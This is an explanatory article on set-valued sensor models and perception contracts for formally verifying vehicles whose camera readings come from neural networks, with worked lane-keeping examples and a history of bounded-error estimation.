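# Set-Valued Sensor Models for Verifying Systems with Learned Perception

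## A learned camera system inside a control loop

A set-valued sensor model is a simplified description of a sensor that gives the set of readings it may return in each physical situation. Researchers in control theory, robotics and program verification use such models to prove that cars, aircraft and robots stay safe when a neural network interprets their camera images. This kind of proof, called formal verification, covers every behaviour within its stated assumptions, whereas simulations and road tests cover only the runs carried out. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys these proofs and notes that testing works on full-scale systems but guarantees nothing.

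Much of a camera-guided vehicle can be verified with familiar methods, because engineers have spent decades analysing steering programs and vehicle motion. The camera and the network that feed the steering program are harder to verify.

### The car and its loop

The usual example is a car that keeps its lane by camera. European Union rules make emergency lane-keeping systems compulsory, which correct the car's path when the driver drifts out of the lane unintentionally. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out every part of a lane-keeping system for a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle.

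The car's state, x, is its true physical situation. On a straight road, it consists of three numbers: the distance of the centre of the front axle along the road (p), its sideways distance from the lane's centre line (y), and the car's heading (θ). The image from the car's camera depends on the state, since a road looks different from the edge of the lane than from the middle. The image also depends on the environment, e, which consists of the light, the road surface and the type of lane marking. In this model, the environment does not affect the car's dynamics.

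The perception module, h, turns the image into a reading, z, which some papers call a percept or an observation. It uses LaneNet, a published neural network that picks out the pixels belonging to lane markings in a colour image of 512 by 256 pixels, or roughly 393,000 colour values. Further code fits a curve to those pixels and converts it into a view from above. The resulting reading consists of two numbers: d, the estimated distance from the lane centre, and ψ, the estimated angle between the car and the lane. The steering program receives only these two numbers.

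That program is the controller, g. Hsieh and colleagues use the Stanley controller, a standard steering rule, which computes the steering angle δ as

δ = ψ + arctan(K·d / v)

where v is the forward speed and K a constant that sets how hard the car steers back toward the centre. The rule also caps δ at the largest angle the steering allows. The signs of d and ψ are such that, with a correct reading, an offset to one side steers the car toward the other.

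The dynamics, f, give the state one time step later. For this car they are the kinematic bicycle model, a textbook simplification that treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel:

p(t+1) = p(t) + v·cos(θ(t) + δ)·Δt

y(t+1) = y(t) + v·sin(θ(t) + δ)·Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v·sin(δ)·Δt / L

Here Δt is the length of the time step and L the distance between the axles. With s for the camera, one turn of the whole loop is

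x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(s(x(t), e))))

and it is easiest to read from the inside outward. The camera s takes the state x(t) and the environment e and produces an image. The perception module h turns the image into a reading, the controller g turns the reading into a steering angle, and the dynamics f combine that angle with the old state to give the new one. Then the camera takes another image from the new state. The environment carries no time index because Hsieh and colleagues hold it constant during a run; they concede that on a real road it may change. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, fold camera and network into a single function h(x, e), which makes no difference to the argument.

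The scheme fits other vehicles. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes an aircraft that taxis down a runway with the help of a camera on its wing. Each part of the car's loop has a counterpart in the aircraft's.

| Part | Lane-keeping car | Taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| State x | Position and heading | Distance from the runway's centre line, heading error |
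| Environment e | Light, road surface, type of marking | Other differences between images at the same state, such as position along the runway |
| Image | 512 × 256 pixels, colour | 8 × 16 pixels, greyscale |
| Reading z | Estimated distance from lane centre and angle to the lane | Estimated distance from centre line and heading error |
| Controller g | Stanley rule | Weighted sum of the two estimates |
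| Unsafe states | More than half a lane width from the centre | More than 10 metres from the centre line |

The boundary between state and environment is a modeling choice. In the aircraft example, the position along the runway is as physical as anything in the state, but the analysts treated it as part of the environment because the safety question does not depend on it.

A wrong reading causes harm through the control loop. For example, a car is in the exact middle of the lane, pointing straight ahead and travelling at 5 metres per second, with K = 1, two metres between the axles and a time step of a tenth of a second. If the reading puts the car half a metre off centre, the controller steers by arctan(0.1), a little under 6 degrees. By the next image, the car has moved 5 centimetres sideways and turned by about 1.4 degrees. One such error is harmless. If the same error persists, the car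 settles half a metre from the true centre, where the wrong reading is zero. That offset is tolerable in a lane four metres wide. But if the error grows faster than the true offset, and in the opposite direction, the controller steers away from the centre and the car leaves the lane. The amount of error the system can tolerate therefore depends on where the car is and on the readings that follow.

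### What a safety analysis asks

A safety analysis starts from a set of unsafe states. Hsieh and colleagues count a state as unsafe if |y| > W/2, where W is the lane width, four metres in their study. Since y measures the position of the axle's centre, half the car can be over the line before this happens. A stricter analyst would subtract half the car's width from the limit. The analyst also chooses the initial states and the range of environments the safety claim covers. In this study, the car starts up to 1.2 metres off centre and up to 15 degrees off the lane's direction, on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day or at dawn.

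A run is the sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on that the loop produces from one initial state in one environment. The car is safe if no run from an allowed initial state in an allowed environment reaches an unsafe state.

There are infinitely many such runs, so analysts cannot check them one by one and instead work with sets of states. The reachable set contains every state the system can get to from its initial states, and the system is safe exactly when that set contains no unsafe state. Tools seldom compute this set exactly. They compute an over-approximation, which is a larger set guaranteed to include it. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the unsafe states may lie outside the true reachable set. Akinwande and colleagues note that the approximation error also accumulates, since each step of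 the computation starts from the previous step's approximation.

An invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside, and it lets the analyst prove safety without following runs step by step. To confirm that a set is an invariant, the analyst only needs to check that from every state in the set, the next state is also in the set. If the set also contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones, then by induction the car is safe for runs of any length. The hard part is finding such a set. The whole lane does not work, because a car at the edge and pointing outward is about to leave it. A plausible candidate includes states near the edge only if the car is heading back inward.

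### Why the network resists proof

Existing methods would solve much of the problem if the readings were always right. Simulations by Miao and colleagues show how much wrong readings can matter. They simulated a car that keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, on three stretches of road, in six kinds of weather and with three controllers, which makes 54 scenarios. When the simulator supplied the true values, the car finished all 54 safely. When the readings came from LaneNet and YOLO, a widely used object-detection network, it safely finished only the 9 scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, it left the lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The researchers deliberately included five kinds of extreme weather, so these results don't estimate how often such cars fail in general. But both series used the same roads, weather and controllers, and differed only in the readings.

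The obvious remedy is to verify the network. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes this as determining whether a specific claim about the network's outputs holds, given its inputs. Existing tools can do this for some networks, such as a neural controller that takes in a few numbers like distance and speed, because such a controller usually has only a handful of simple layers.

To claim that a perception network is correct, one would have to state roughly that, for every image taken half a metre to the left of the lane centre, the reading d corresponds to half a metre. Stating this mathematically requires a formula that picks out, from all possible grids of 512 by 256 coloured pixels, the ones that show a lane from half a metre left of its centre, whether the paint is fresh or worn and the road dry or wet. Nobody has such a formula, and Hsieh and colleagues, who use this example, remark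 that thresholds on pixel brightness hardly define a lane. Engineers train a network because they cannot write such a formula, which would let them read the offset directly without a network.

Without a specification, verification tools can still prove that small changes to the pixels of a given image leave the network's output nearly unchanged. Such a proof only compares the network's outputs with each other, so a network that placed every car half a metre too far to the left could pass. A network can also fail the test because of adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to produce a wrong output, even though an occasional misreading may well have little effect on a moving car. The lack of a specification also hampers ordinary engineering, since unit tests and modular design depend on specifications, as Miao and colleagues observe.

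Even with a specification, the network would be too large to verify. In 2022 Hsieh and colleagues reported that the networks in their study were significantly larger than any in the field's verification competition, and that the largest images they knew of in a closed-loop proof were black-and-white and measured 16 by 16 pixels. Methods have improved since then, but not enough to handle this network. Akinwande and colleagues studied an emergency-braking car with greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels and reached a verdict on all 10,000 blocks of starting conditions, using 1,043 GPU-hours. Those verdicts apply to a learned model that stands in for the camera. LaneNet's images are in colour and have 128 times as many pixels as the images in that study.

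A proof about the whole loop also needs the camera's function s, for which no formula exists. Engineers may not know all the conditions that affect the image, and they do not know exactly how the known ones affect it. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that proving anything mathematically about s makes no sense. Miao and colleagues rely on domain experts to name the conditions that matter most. The state also complicates the image, and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) mentions that images may blur at high speed.

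The requirement on the whole car has none of these problems, because it can be stated without referring to pixels, as in "stay within half a lane width of the centre". UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which governs the approval of driver-assistance systems, requires that an active lane-keeping feature, within its boundary conditions, prevent the vehicle from unintentionally crossing a lane marking. Manufacturers specify the sideways acceleration up to which this holds, at most 3 m/s² for passenger cars, and the regulation accepts that the system may not reach the specified value in bad weather, with different tyres or on a sloping road. The requirement therefore applies over a limited range of environments, much as the mathematical version does. Approval is based on audits, physical tests and monitoring in service rather than a proof, and the driver remains responsible throughout.

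### Describing the error without the pixels

An analyst can therefore specify exactly what the car must do, but not what the network must do with an image. The analyst can instead treat the camera and network as one unit and describe how its readings relate to the state, without modeling the image. Engineers can calculate the true values of d and ψ from the state with simple geometry. The state is known at every moment in a simulator, and accurate positioning equipment can provide it during road trials, so engineers can measure the error of each reading without defining what a lane looks like in pixels.

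Analysts can describe the network's error with one fixed distance r, meaning that in every state the reading lies within r of the truth. They can instead use a probability distribution over readings for each state, which they usually estimate by counting the network's right and wrong answers on a test dataset. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) allows ranges of probabilities in place of single numbers. A third option is to give a set of possible readings for each state, without probabilities.

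## The sensor that may return any value in a set

A ruler accurate to 1 mm is a simple sensor of this kind. If a board is 250 mm long, the ruler may give any reading from 249 to 251 mm. The 1 mm accuracy does not determine whether readings near 250 are more common than readings near 251, or whether a ruler that reads 0.4 mm too long today will do so tomorrow.

For a true length x in millimetres, the set of possible readings is [x − 1, x + 1], where the square brackets stand for all the numbers between the two ends, including the ends themselves. A sensor whose error is at most r has

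M(x) = [x − r, x + r]

The set-valued sensor model is the function M, which assigns a set of readings to every state. The set contains only the true value when r is zero, meaning the sensor is perfect, and every possible reading when r is very large.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) studied the same simulated car and network earlier, in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. They point out that both extremes are useless for a camera. A model that allows only the network's actual reading for each state and environment is as hard to analyse as the network itself. A model that allows every reading is easy to understand, but the car is not safe under it.

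The analyst puts M into the control loop in place of the camera and the network:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(z)), where z is any reading in M(x(t))

The controller g and the dynamics f are unchanged, but the model no longer includes the image. In the original loop, an initial state and an environment determined exactly one run. Here each state can have many next states, one for each steering angle that an allowed reading can produce, and a run is any sequence of states produced by picking one allowed reading at every step.

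### Sets that change with the state

A fixed r suits a ruler better than it suits a camera. Hsieh and colleagues found that LaneNet's readings were biased, and biased differently in different parts of the lane, so that the average reading did not coincide with the true value. A model can take this into account if the centre c and the radius r both depend on the state:

M(x) = [c(x) − r(x), c(x) + r(x)]

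Suppose that a network underestimates large offsets and becomes less consistent toward the edge of the lane. An analyst might choose c = 0.8·d* and r = 0.1 + 0.05·|d*|, where d* is the true offset in metres. In the middle of the lane, the network may be wrong by up to 10 cm either way. When the true offset is 1.5 m, the reading may be anything from 1.025 to 1.375 m. The set doesn't have to contain the true value, and here it doesn't, because M describes the sensor's readings rather than the car's position. An interval centred on the true value would have to run from 1.025 to 1.975 m to include the same readings, making it almost three times as wide.

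Since each LaneNet reading is a pair (d, ψ), Hsieh and colleagues use discs instead of intervals. They divide the state space into regions and give each region i its own disc:

M(x) = { z : ‖z − (A_i·z* + b_i)‖ ≤ r_i }

Here z* is the pair of true values, and the double bars denote ordinary distance. The matrix A_i and the vector b_i stretch and shift the true values to the point around which the network's readings cluster in that region, and r_i is the disc's radius. Unlike a rectangle, a disc excludes readings in which both numbers have close to their largest error. A plain disc also treats an error of one metre in d as equal to an error of one radian, about 57 degrees, in ψ. The method works with other distance measures too, so an analyst can rescale the two numbers first.

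A set can also have gaps. If a lane detector sometimes locks on to the neighbouring lane, its reading is either roughly right or wrong by roughly one lane width. Two separate intervals describe this better than one long interval that also includes the values between them.

Hsieh and colleagues' definition allows M to depend on the environment as well as the state, so the sets could be smaller for a dry road at noon than for a wet one at dawn. Their discs do not vary with the environment, however, so one disc has to cover every lighting condition and road surface in the study.

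M depends only on the present state, but the output of some sensors depends on earlier states. *11.1.1 Sensors*, a section of LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* (2020), gives the example of a sensor that reports the system's exact state from some steps earlier. A perception module that averages its last few images is similar. The analyst can handle this by including the earlier states in x, or by widening the sets to cover the effect of the delay.

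### What "any value" means

M assigns no likelihoods to the readings in the set, so it is the same model whether a reading at the edge turns up in every second image or once in ten years. M also doesn't specify how a reading is produced. The error may stay the same for a whole run, change sign with every image, drift slowly from one end of the set to the other, or even depend on what the car has just done. Each of these patterns is a run of the model, so a safety proof has to cover them all.

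The set model covers errors that persist, without anyone having to estimate how often they happen. Worn paint on one side of a road, for example, can mislead a network in the same direction for as long as the paint stays worn. The car in the earlier example receives ten images a second and settles half a metre off centre if every reading has the same half-metre error. If an analyst instead assumed that each error was independent of the others and equally likely to point left or right, ten seconds of errors to the left would have a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10³⁰, and the analyst would ignore the possibility.

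The drawback is that an analyst cannot discount unlikely sequences of readings. If any allowed sequence takes the car out of its lane, the proof fails, even if that sequence would occur only once in a billion hours of driving. The analyst also cannot tell from the model how often the sequence would occur.

### Why the set is not a uniform distribution

The statement that a reading may take any value between 249 and 251 mm is much weaker than the statement that all these values are equally likely. Suppose that someone measures the 250 mm board a hundred times and averages the readings. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed, they mostly cancel, and the average is typically within about 0.06 mm of the true length. Under the set model, all hundred readings may be 1 mm too long, in which case the average is also 1 mm too long.

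A uniform distribution also depends on the quantity over which it is defined. Suppose a sensor shows only that a car is travelling at between 10 and 20 metres per second. A uniform distribution over speed puts half of the probability on speeds below 15 metres per second. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a uniform distribution over braking distance puts half of the probability on speeds below 15.8 metres per second. The two distributions give different probabilities for the same speeds, although both are meant to represent the same ignorance. A set avoids this problem because the speeds from 10 to 20 metres per second correspond to exactly one set of braking distances.

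In LaValle's model, a sensor's reading depends on the state and on a disturbance, which he calls a nature sensing action. In the nondeterministic version, the designer knows only which disturbances are possible, so each state has a set of possible readings. The probabilistic version adds the probability of each disturbance, which gives a distribution over those readings. *11.4.1 Discrete-Stage Information Spaces*, a later section of the same book, extends this to continuous states, where the set of possible disturbances may depend on the state.

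One of his examples shows how much information the probabilities can hold. A sensor reports whether a whole number is odd or even, but a disturbance may add 1 to the number first. Both reports are possible for every number, so the sensor is worthless under the nondeterministic model. But if the designer knows that the disturbance adds 1 only one time in ten, the reports can be very useful, because each is right nine times in ten. An analyst who chooses sets gives up any such knowledge.

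### Prediction sets and the way back from a reading

Some perception modules return a set themselves. Given an image, such a module might output a range of 0.9 to 1.3 m for the car's distance from the lane centre. This range is called a prediction set, and techniques such as conformal prediction adjust its width so that it contains the true value at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

A prediction set and M(x) can look identical on paper, but a prediction set contains possible values of the unknown true offset, while M(x) contains possible readings. The module computes a prediction set from one image while the car is driving, and the set is wrong if the true offset falls outside it. The analyst writes down M(x) beforehand for every possible state x, and M is wrong if a reading taken in state x falls outside M(x). The controller can react to a prediction set, for example by slowing down when the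 range is wide, but it cannot look up M(x) because it does not know x.

A perception module that reports a range can also have a set-valued sensor model. Each reading z is then a pair of numbers, the lower and upper ends of the range. For each state, the model gives the set of all ranges that the module may report there.

M is also different from the map that leads back from a reading to the state. For a reading z, the preimage is the set of all states in which the model allows z:

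M⁻¹(z) = { x : z is in M(x) }

The difference is hard to see with the ruler, because a 250 mm board can give readings from 249 to 251 mm and a 250 mm reading can come from boards in the same range. The ranges match only because the error bound is the same everywhere and the readings are centred on the true value. The network that underestimates offsets has neither property. When the car is 1.2 m off centre, the reading lies between 0.80 and 1.12 m, but when the reading is 1.2 m, the car is between 1.29 and 1.73 m off centre, so the two intervals do not overlap.

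Even a flawless sensor can have large preimages. LaValle (2009), in *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces*, mentions the pad in the road at the entrance to a car park, which very reliably detects a car driving over it. Each state allows only one reading, but a detection is compatible with any type of car, at any speed and any position on the pad. A verifier works mainly with M, because proving safety involves starting from a state and determining where the system can go next. Preimages matter when a vehicle has to work out its own state while moving.

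### Noise with bounds but no statistics

Control engineers worked with imperfect sensors long before they had neural networks. In the 1960s they usually treated measurement errors as random, with known statistics. If the system is linear and the errors are Gaussian (distributed along a bell curve) and independent from one moment to the next, a well-known theory gives the controller that performs best on average.

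Two neighbouring articles in the February 1968 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* took another approach. In *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems*, Witsenhausen (1968) studied a system in which the designer knows only a bound on the disturbance. He rated each control rule by the highest cost that any permitted disturbance could cause, which he called the guaranteed performance. His controller still received exact values of the state at fixed times, so the uncertainty was in the system's motion, not in the sensor.

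Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, extended the idea to the sensor. He assumed that the observation errors and the system's inputs were unknown except for bounds on their magnitude or energy. He wanted to track a target that tries to escape. A pilot evading a pursuer has reason to turn unpredictably, so statistics from earlier flights are a poor guide to the next turn, but the aircraft's physical limits still hold. Schweppe's method keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that always contains the target's true state. He said that nobody had yet evaluated how well the method performed.

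In *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations* (October 1968), Witsenhausen worked out how the exact set of possible states changes with each new observation. He noted that this set has the same role as the probability distribution over states in the statistical theory.

These papers established the technique. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) explains most clearly why an engineer would want it. Bertsekas and Rhodes describe it as useful when a designer can get bounds more easily than probabilities, or when the system must meet its tolerances with certainty, not just perform well on average. They mention chemical plants, where the process has to avoid a critical region, and spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere.

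Bertsekas and Rhodes acknowledged the pessimism of this approach, writing that one must treat Nature as an active adversary to guarantee a result under all disturbances. They describe control as a game in which the controller and Nature move in turn, and each knows all the earlier moves. The controller wins if the system stays inside a "target tube", a prescribed set of states for each time step. Under this strict reading of "any value in the set", the disturbance may be the one that does the most harm at that moment. A controller that wins against this adversary also keeps the system inside the tube under every less hostile pattern of errors.

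The approach could be as fast as the statistical one. In a companion paper on estimating the state, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) first limited the total energy of all the errors over a run. The possible states then form an ellipsoid, and the equations for its centre are those of the Kalman filter, the standard statistical method for linear systems. They considered a limit on the error at each instant more important in practice, which is also the kind of limit M imposes. Under this limit, the exact set of possible states is not an ellipsoid, and their method computes a larger ellipsoid that contains it.

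In these papers the reading has the form z = C·x + v, where C is a matrix that picks out the measured quantities and v is an error from a fixed set V. In the notation used here,

M(x) = { C·x + v : v is in V }

At a given time, the set of readings therefore has the same size and shape in every state and only its position changes, which describes LaneNet poorly, though it would suit a ruler.

Later work gave further reasons and loosened these restrictions. *New Results for State Estimation* (Hanebeck and Horn) combined random and bounded errors in a single estimator. The bounded errors included geometric tolerances and possibly correlated noise sources whose underlying distribution is unknown. *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (Baras and Patel, 1998) treated nonlinear systems under persistent bounded noise, again as a game between the controller and the system.

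### Robots that assemble parts

Roboticists came to use sets through assembly work. When a robot pushes a peg into a hole, the clearance is often smaller than the robot's positioning error, so it can't simply move to the right coordinates and push. In *Automatic Synthesis of Fine-Motion Strategies for Robots*, Lozano-Perez, Mason and Taylor (1984) proposed a method that plans such movements automatically from the shapes of the parts and explicit estimates of sensing and control errors. Importantly, the method includes criteria for whether a plan is correct.

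Mason (1983), in *Automatic Planning of Fine Motions*, gives each sensor a tolerance ε. If the true position is c, the sensor may report any position within ε of c. Likewise, if the sensor reports c, the true position may be anywhere within ε of c. The robot's starting position is known only to lie in some set, and Mason requires a strategy to succeed from every position in that set.

The requirement leads to plans that a planner would not consider if it used only the most likely position. In Mason's example, a point has to reach the bottom of a hole in a flat surface. If it heads straight for the hole, it misses whenever it starts too far to one side. The better plan is to aim to one side of the hole, touch the surface there and then slide back until the point drops in. This gives up the chance of hitting the hole directly, but the robot then knows which direction the hole is in, whatever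 the point's exact starting position was.

A set was the natural choice here because the planner had to decide whether a plan always works, which depends on the limits of the error, not on how often each error occurs. Mason noted that some of his plans could finish early with luck, but that he could not use the sets to choose between plans by their chance of doing so. He wrote that one would probably want a probability distribution over the uncertain positions to make that choice.

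Mason stressed that nobody had implemented his version of the planner and that some of the sets it requires might not be computable. *Rethinking synthesis of fine-motion strategies*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, called the 1984 paper influential but disputed its premise that fine-motion strategies depend on the fine details of the parts' shapes. According to the report, movements guided by force can be robust with only a rough idea of the geometry. That objection concerns the geometric model more than the error bounds, and the field kept using sets of possible readings, as LaValle's textbook shows.

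### Programs with unknown inputs

Program verification uses a version of this idea called nondeterministic choice. A program's author usually has no probability distribution for the inputs it receives from users, files and other programs, and a program that fails on one rare input still has a bug. A verifier therefore lets an input take any value of the right type, or any value that meets a stated condition, and tries to prove that the program behaves correctly for all of them.

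Hsieh and colleagues use this mechanism in C code that models the car's controller and dynamics. They check the code with CBMC, a tool that translates C programs into logical formulas and searches for inputs that violate a requirement. They replace LaneNet with a short function that first requires the state to lie in one of the regions for which they have a disc. The function then creates a reading z with no assigned value and requires z to lie in the current region's disc. CBMC treats z as an unknown and searches for an allowed value that violates the safety requirement. If it proves that none exists, the requirement holds for every reading in the set.

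The tool doesn't need probabilities for this, and having them wouldn't help. Checking the code also catches problems that a proof about the formulas would miss. For example, programmers often replace the arctangent in the Stanley rule with the function atan2, which handles division by zero, and it isn't obvious that a proof about the original formula still applies after that change.

Althoff and Dolan, in *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, apply the same approach to the continuous motion of vehicles. They compute every position that a car can reach while it follows a planned path with noisy sensors. The noise may be any signal that stays within given limits, however fast or slowly it varies. They argue for sets over simulation because a reachable set encloses all possible behaviours at once, while the number of simulations needed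 to cover them to a given degree typically grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities.

In the paper's example, a pedestrian steps into the road, and the car has to brake and swerve without hitting an oncoming vehicle. The position readings may be wrong by up to 8 cm in each direction and the heading by up to 0.2 degrees. The computation shows that, under the paper's assumptions about how the other driver behaves, the car stays on the road and avoids the other vehicle for every error within these limits.

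### The missing datasheet

Althoff and Dolan took the limits for position and heading from the published specification of a commercial system that combines satellite positioning with motion sensors. The specification gave standard deviations, which measure the typical size of an error, rather than hard limits, so they set the limit at four standard deviations. If the errors are Gaussian, a reading stays within that limit with a probability of 0.99994.

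Even so, a car that takes a hundred independent readings a second would get one outside the limits a little less than every three minutes on average. Real positioning errors are not independent, so this figure only indicates the scale. A set can be made by cutting the tails off a distribution, and a proof based on the set does not cover those tails.

Hsieh and colleagues call the set-valued approach "a standard way for modeling noisy sensors" without citing a source. It is standard in the sense of being established, since control theorists had used such models for half a century by then, but this doesn't mean that most engineers use them. LaValle wrote in 2009 that people usually handle sensor uncertainty with statistical models, and he gave satellite positioning with Gaussian noise as an example.

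A set-valued model of a neural network has the same form in a proof as a set-valued model of a ruler, so the controller, the dynamics and the verification tool need no changes. The two models differ in where the set comes from. The maker of an instrument can calibrate it against a better one, state an error bound and name the conditions under which the bound holds. This is already difficult for some instruments. LaValle notes that the errors of a satellite receiver are hard to analyse because trees, for example, may block the satellites. A camera and a network cannot be given a bound in this way, because nobody fully knows how the environment affects the readings. A car maker that trains a lane-detection network therefore has no specification guaranteeing that the network's offset estimate will always be within 20 cm of the truth.

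Engineers therefore have to produce the missing figures from recorded readings and the corresponding true values. Hsieh and colleagues find the centres of their discs this way, by fitting a linear formula to the recorded readings in each region, but they calculate each radius from the safety requirement. It is the largest radius for which no allowed reading takes the car out of a chosen invariant, so it describes the error the car can tolerate, unlike a datasheet figure, which describes the instrument's own error. They then test how often LaneNet's readings fall inside the discs, but do not try to prove that they always will.

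## Why a proof about the set covers the real system

A safety proof with a set-valued sensor model describes a simplified car, in which the set M(x) has replaced the camera and the network. The proof applies to the real car if two conditions hold. Conformance is the condition that the real readings always lie in the model's sets:

h(s(x, e)) is in M(x), for every relevant state x and every environment e in a stated range

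Correctness is the condition that the simplified car stays safe whichever allowed readings it receives. A model that satisfies both conditions is a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) define the term in *Refining Perception Contracts*, a study of aircraft and drones that navigate by camera.

Mitra and colleagues call this division of labour an assume-guarantee strategy. The analyst assumes that one component meets its specification, proves the rest of the system safe on that assumption, and checks the assumption separately. Correctness concerns the controller and the vehicle's motion and can be checked without images, while conformance concerns the camera, the network and the environment. They stress that tools for verifying neural networks cannot prove conformance, because those tools relate a network's output to its input image rather than to the true state, which is not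 an input to the network.

### The substitution proof

Hsieh and colleagues prove in a single line that the two conditions are enough. Spelled out, the argument starts with the real car in state x and environment e. The perception module returns the reading z₀ = h(s(x, e)), and the car moves to the state f(x, g(z₀)). From the same state, the model allows every next state in the set

{ f(x, g(z)) : z is in M(x) }

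By conformance, z₀ is one of the readings in M(x). The real next state is therefore one of the next states in this set.

The same reasoning applies at each later step. The real car and the model start in the same state x(0). The model allows the real x(1) as a next state from x(0), the real x(2) as a next state from x(1), and so on, so the whole real run is also a run of the model. By correctness, no run of the model reaches an unsafe state, so the real run doesn't either.

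Every real run is a run of the model, so a proof that the model is safe also covers the real car. But the model usually has many runs that the real car cannot produce, so the real car may still be safe even if an analyst finds a run of the model that ends in a crash. To show that the crash can really happen, the analyst would have to find an environment in which the real camera and network return the readings from that run.

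The vehicle's motion can be uncertain too, for example because of wind. Hsieh and colleagues note that the method needs little change if f gives several possible next states instead of one. The proof then also requires the real next state to be among those that f gives for the real reading.

### Checking a single step

If the analyst has a suitable invariant, one step is all that needs checking. Miao and colleagues define a perception contract in this way, for an invariant R that contains no unsafe states:

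- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment e in the range, h(s(x, e)) is in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R and every reading z in M(x), f(x, g(z)) is in R.

If the car's state x is in R, its reading is in M(x) by conformance, so its next state is also in R by correctness. A car that starts in R therefore stays there however long it runs. This argument needs conformance only inside R, so it holds even if the network fails completely elsewhere.

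A small example makes it possible to do the whole calculation by hand. A car corrects half of its measured offset at every step:

x′ = x − 0.5z + d

Here x is the true offset from the lane centre in metres, z is the reading and x′ is the next offset. The letter d now stands for a disturbance such as a crosswind, which moves the car by at most 0.1 m per step. The sensor model is M(x) = [x − r, x + r]. If the car is 2 m wide and the lane 3.6 m, a wheel touches the marking at an offset of 0.8 m, so the analyst wants to show that |x| ≤ 0.8 is an invariant.

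Any allowed reading has the form z = x + v, where the error v is at most r in size. Substituting this gives

x′ = 0.5x − 0.5v + d, and therefore |x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5r + 0.1

When |x| is at most 0.8, the right-hand side is at most 0.5 + 0.5r, which stays within 0.8 exactly when r ≤ 0.6. The car therefore stays in its lane even if the network misjudges the offset by up to 60 cm, in either direction and in any pattern. With a larger r the invariant fails, because a car at 0.8 m can receive the error v = −r while the wind pushes it outward by 0.1 m, which takes it past 0.8 m to 0.5 + 0.5r.

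A more accurate network gives a tighter bound. With r = 0.3, the inequality becomes |x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.25. A car that starts at 0.8 m is within 0.65 m after one step, 0.575 m after two and 0.5375 m after three. Each step halves the distance between the bound and 0.5 m, so 0.5 m is the long-run bound. No smaller bound is valid under this model, since a car at 0.5 m that keeps receiving an error of −0.3 m and a push of 0.1 m stays there. Perception contributes 0.3 m of the long-run bound and the wind 0.2 m.

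### Following the reachable set

A fixed invariant suits a car that has to stay in its lane indefinitely, but it suits a landing less well because the permitted region narrows as the aircraft descends. Li and colleagues studied a simulated aircraft that starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point and 120 m above the ground. A network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft has to stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes or abandon the approach, which is expensive.

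For such a requirement the analyst computes the model's reachable set one step at a time. Let S(0) be the set of initial states, and let

S(t+1) = { f(x, g(z)) : x is in S(t) and z is in M(x) }

The analyst then checks that each S(t) lies inside the box for that time. In practice, the tool computes an over-approximation of each set. Unlike a proof with an invariant, the result holds only for the steps the tool has computed.

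The sets that Li and colleagues computed fit inside the boxes for one group of starting positions and a restricted range of light intensities and sun angles. The proof covers every landing from those positions under those lighting conditions, provided the perception module conforms.

### Where conformance has to hold

Conformance is needed only in the states that the real system reaches. Requiring it in every conceivable state would be unreasonable, since a lane-detection network, for example, has no sensible reading to return when the car is facing a wall. But the states the system reaches depend on its readings, so the analyst seems to need the reachable states to establish conformance, and conformance to find the reachable states.

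Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the substitution proof "may seem circular" because it presupposes a set that contains every state the real system reaches. They reply that this set can be a very crude over-approximation, and that the contract built on it can still be used to prove a much stronger requirement. For an aircraft, limits on speed and turning rate already give such a set, whatever the camera reports.

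Induction removes the circularity without any prior estimate. The sets S(t) depend on M, the controller and the dynamics, but not on the real camera, so the analyst can compute them before knowing anything about the real system's runs. The remaining assumption is that the perception module conforms in every state in these sets. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The real initial state x(0) is in S(0), because S(0) contains all initial states.
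2. If x(t) is in S(t), the perception module conforms there, so the real reading lies in M(x(t)).
3. The next real state is then among those that the model allows, so x(t+1) is in S(t+1).

The argument uses conformance in a state only after showing that the state belongs to the model's reachable set. Conformance at one time step supports a conclusion only about the next step, so the argument is not circular. Computer scientists met the same problem of circularity in systems whose components each rely on assumptions about the others. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), a paper on verifying computer networks, cites 1981 work by Misra and Chandy that used induction over time to justify such reasoning.

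In the lane example, suppose the car starts with an offset of at most 0.6 m, and engineers have tested the network over that range and established an error bound of 0.5 m. The next offset can be as large as 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.65 m, where the network is untested, so the proof can't continue. With the same error bound, the long-run limit is 0.7 m, so the engineers have to extend their tests to 0.7 m. If the bound still holds, |x| ≤ 0.7 is an invariant and the proof is complete. Otherwise, they need a larger r for those states and have to repeat the calculation.

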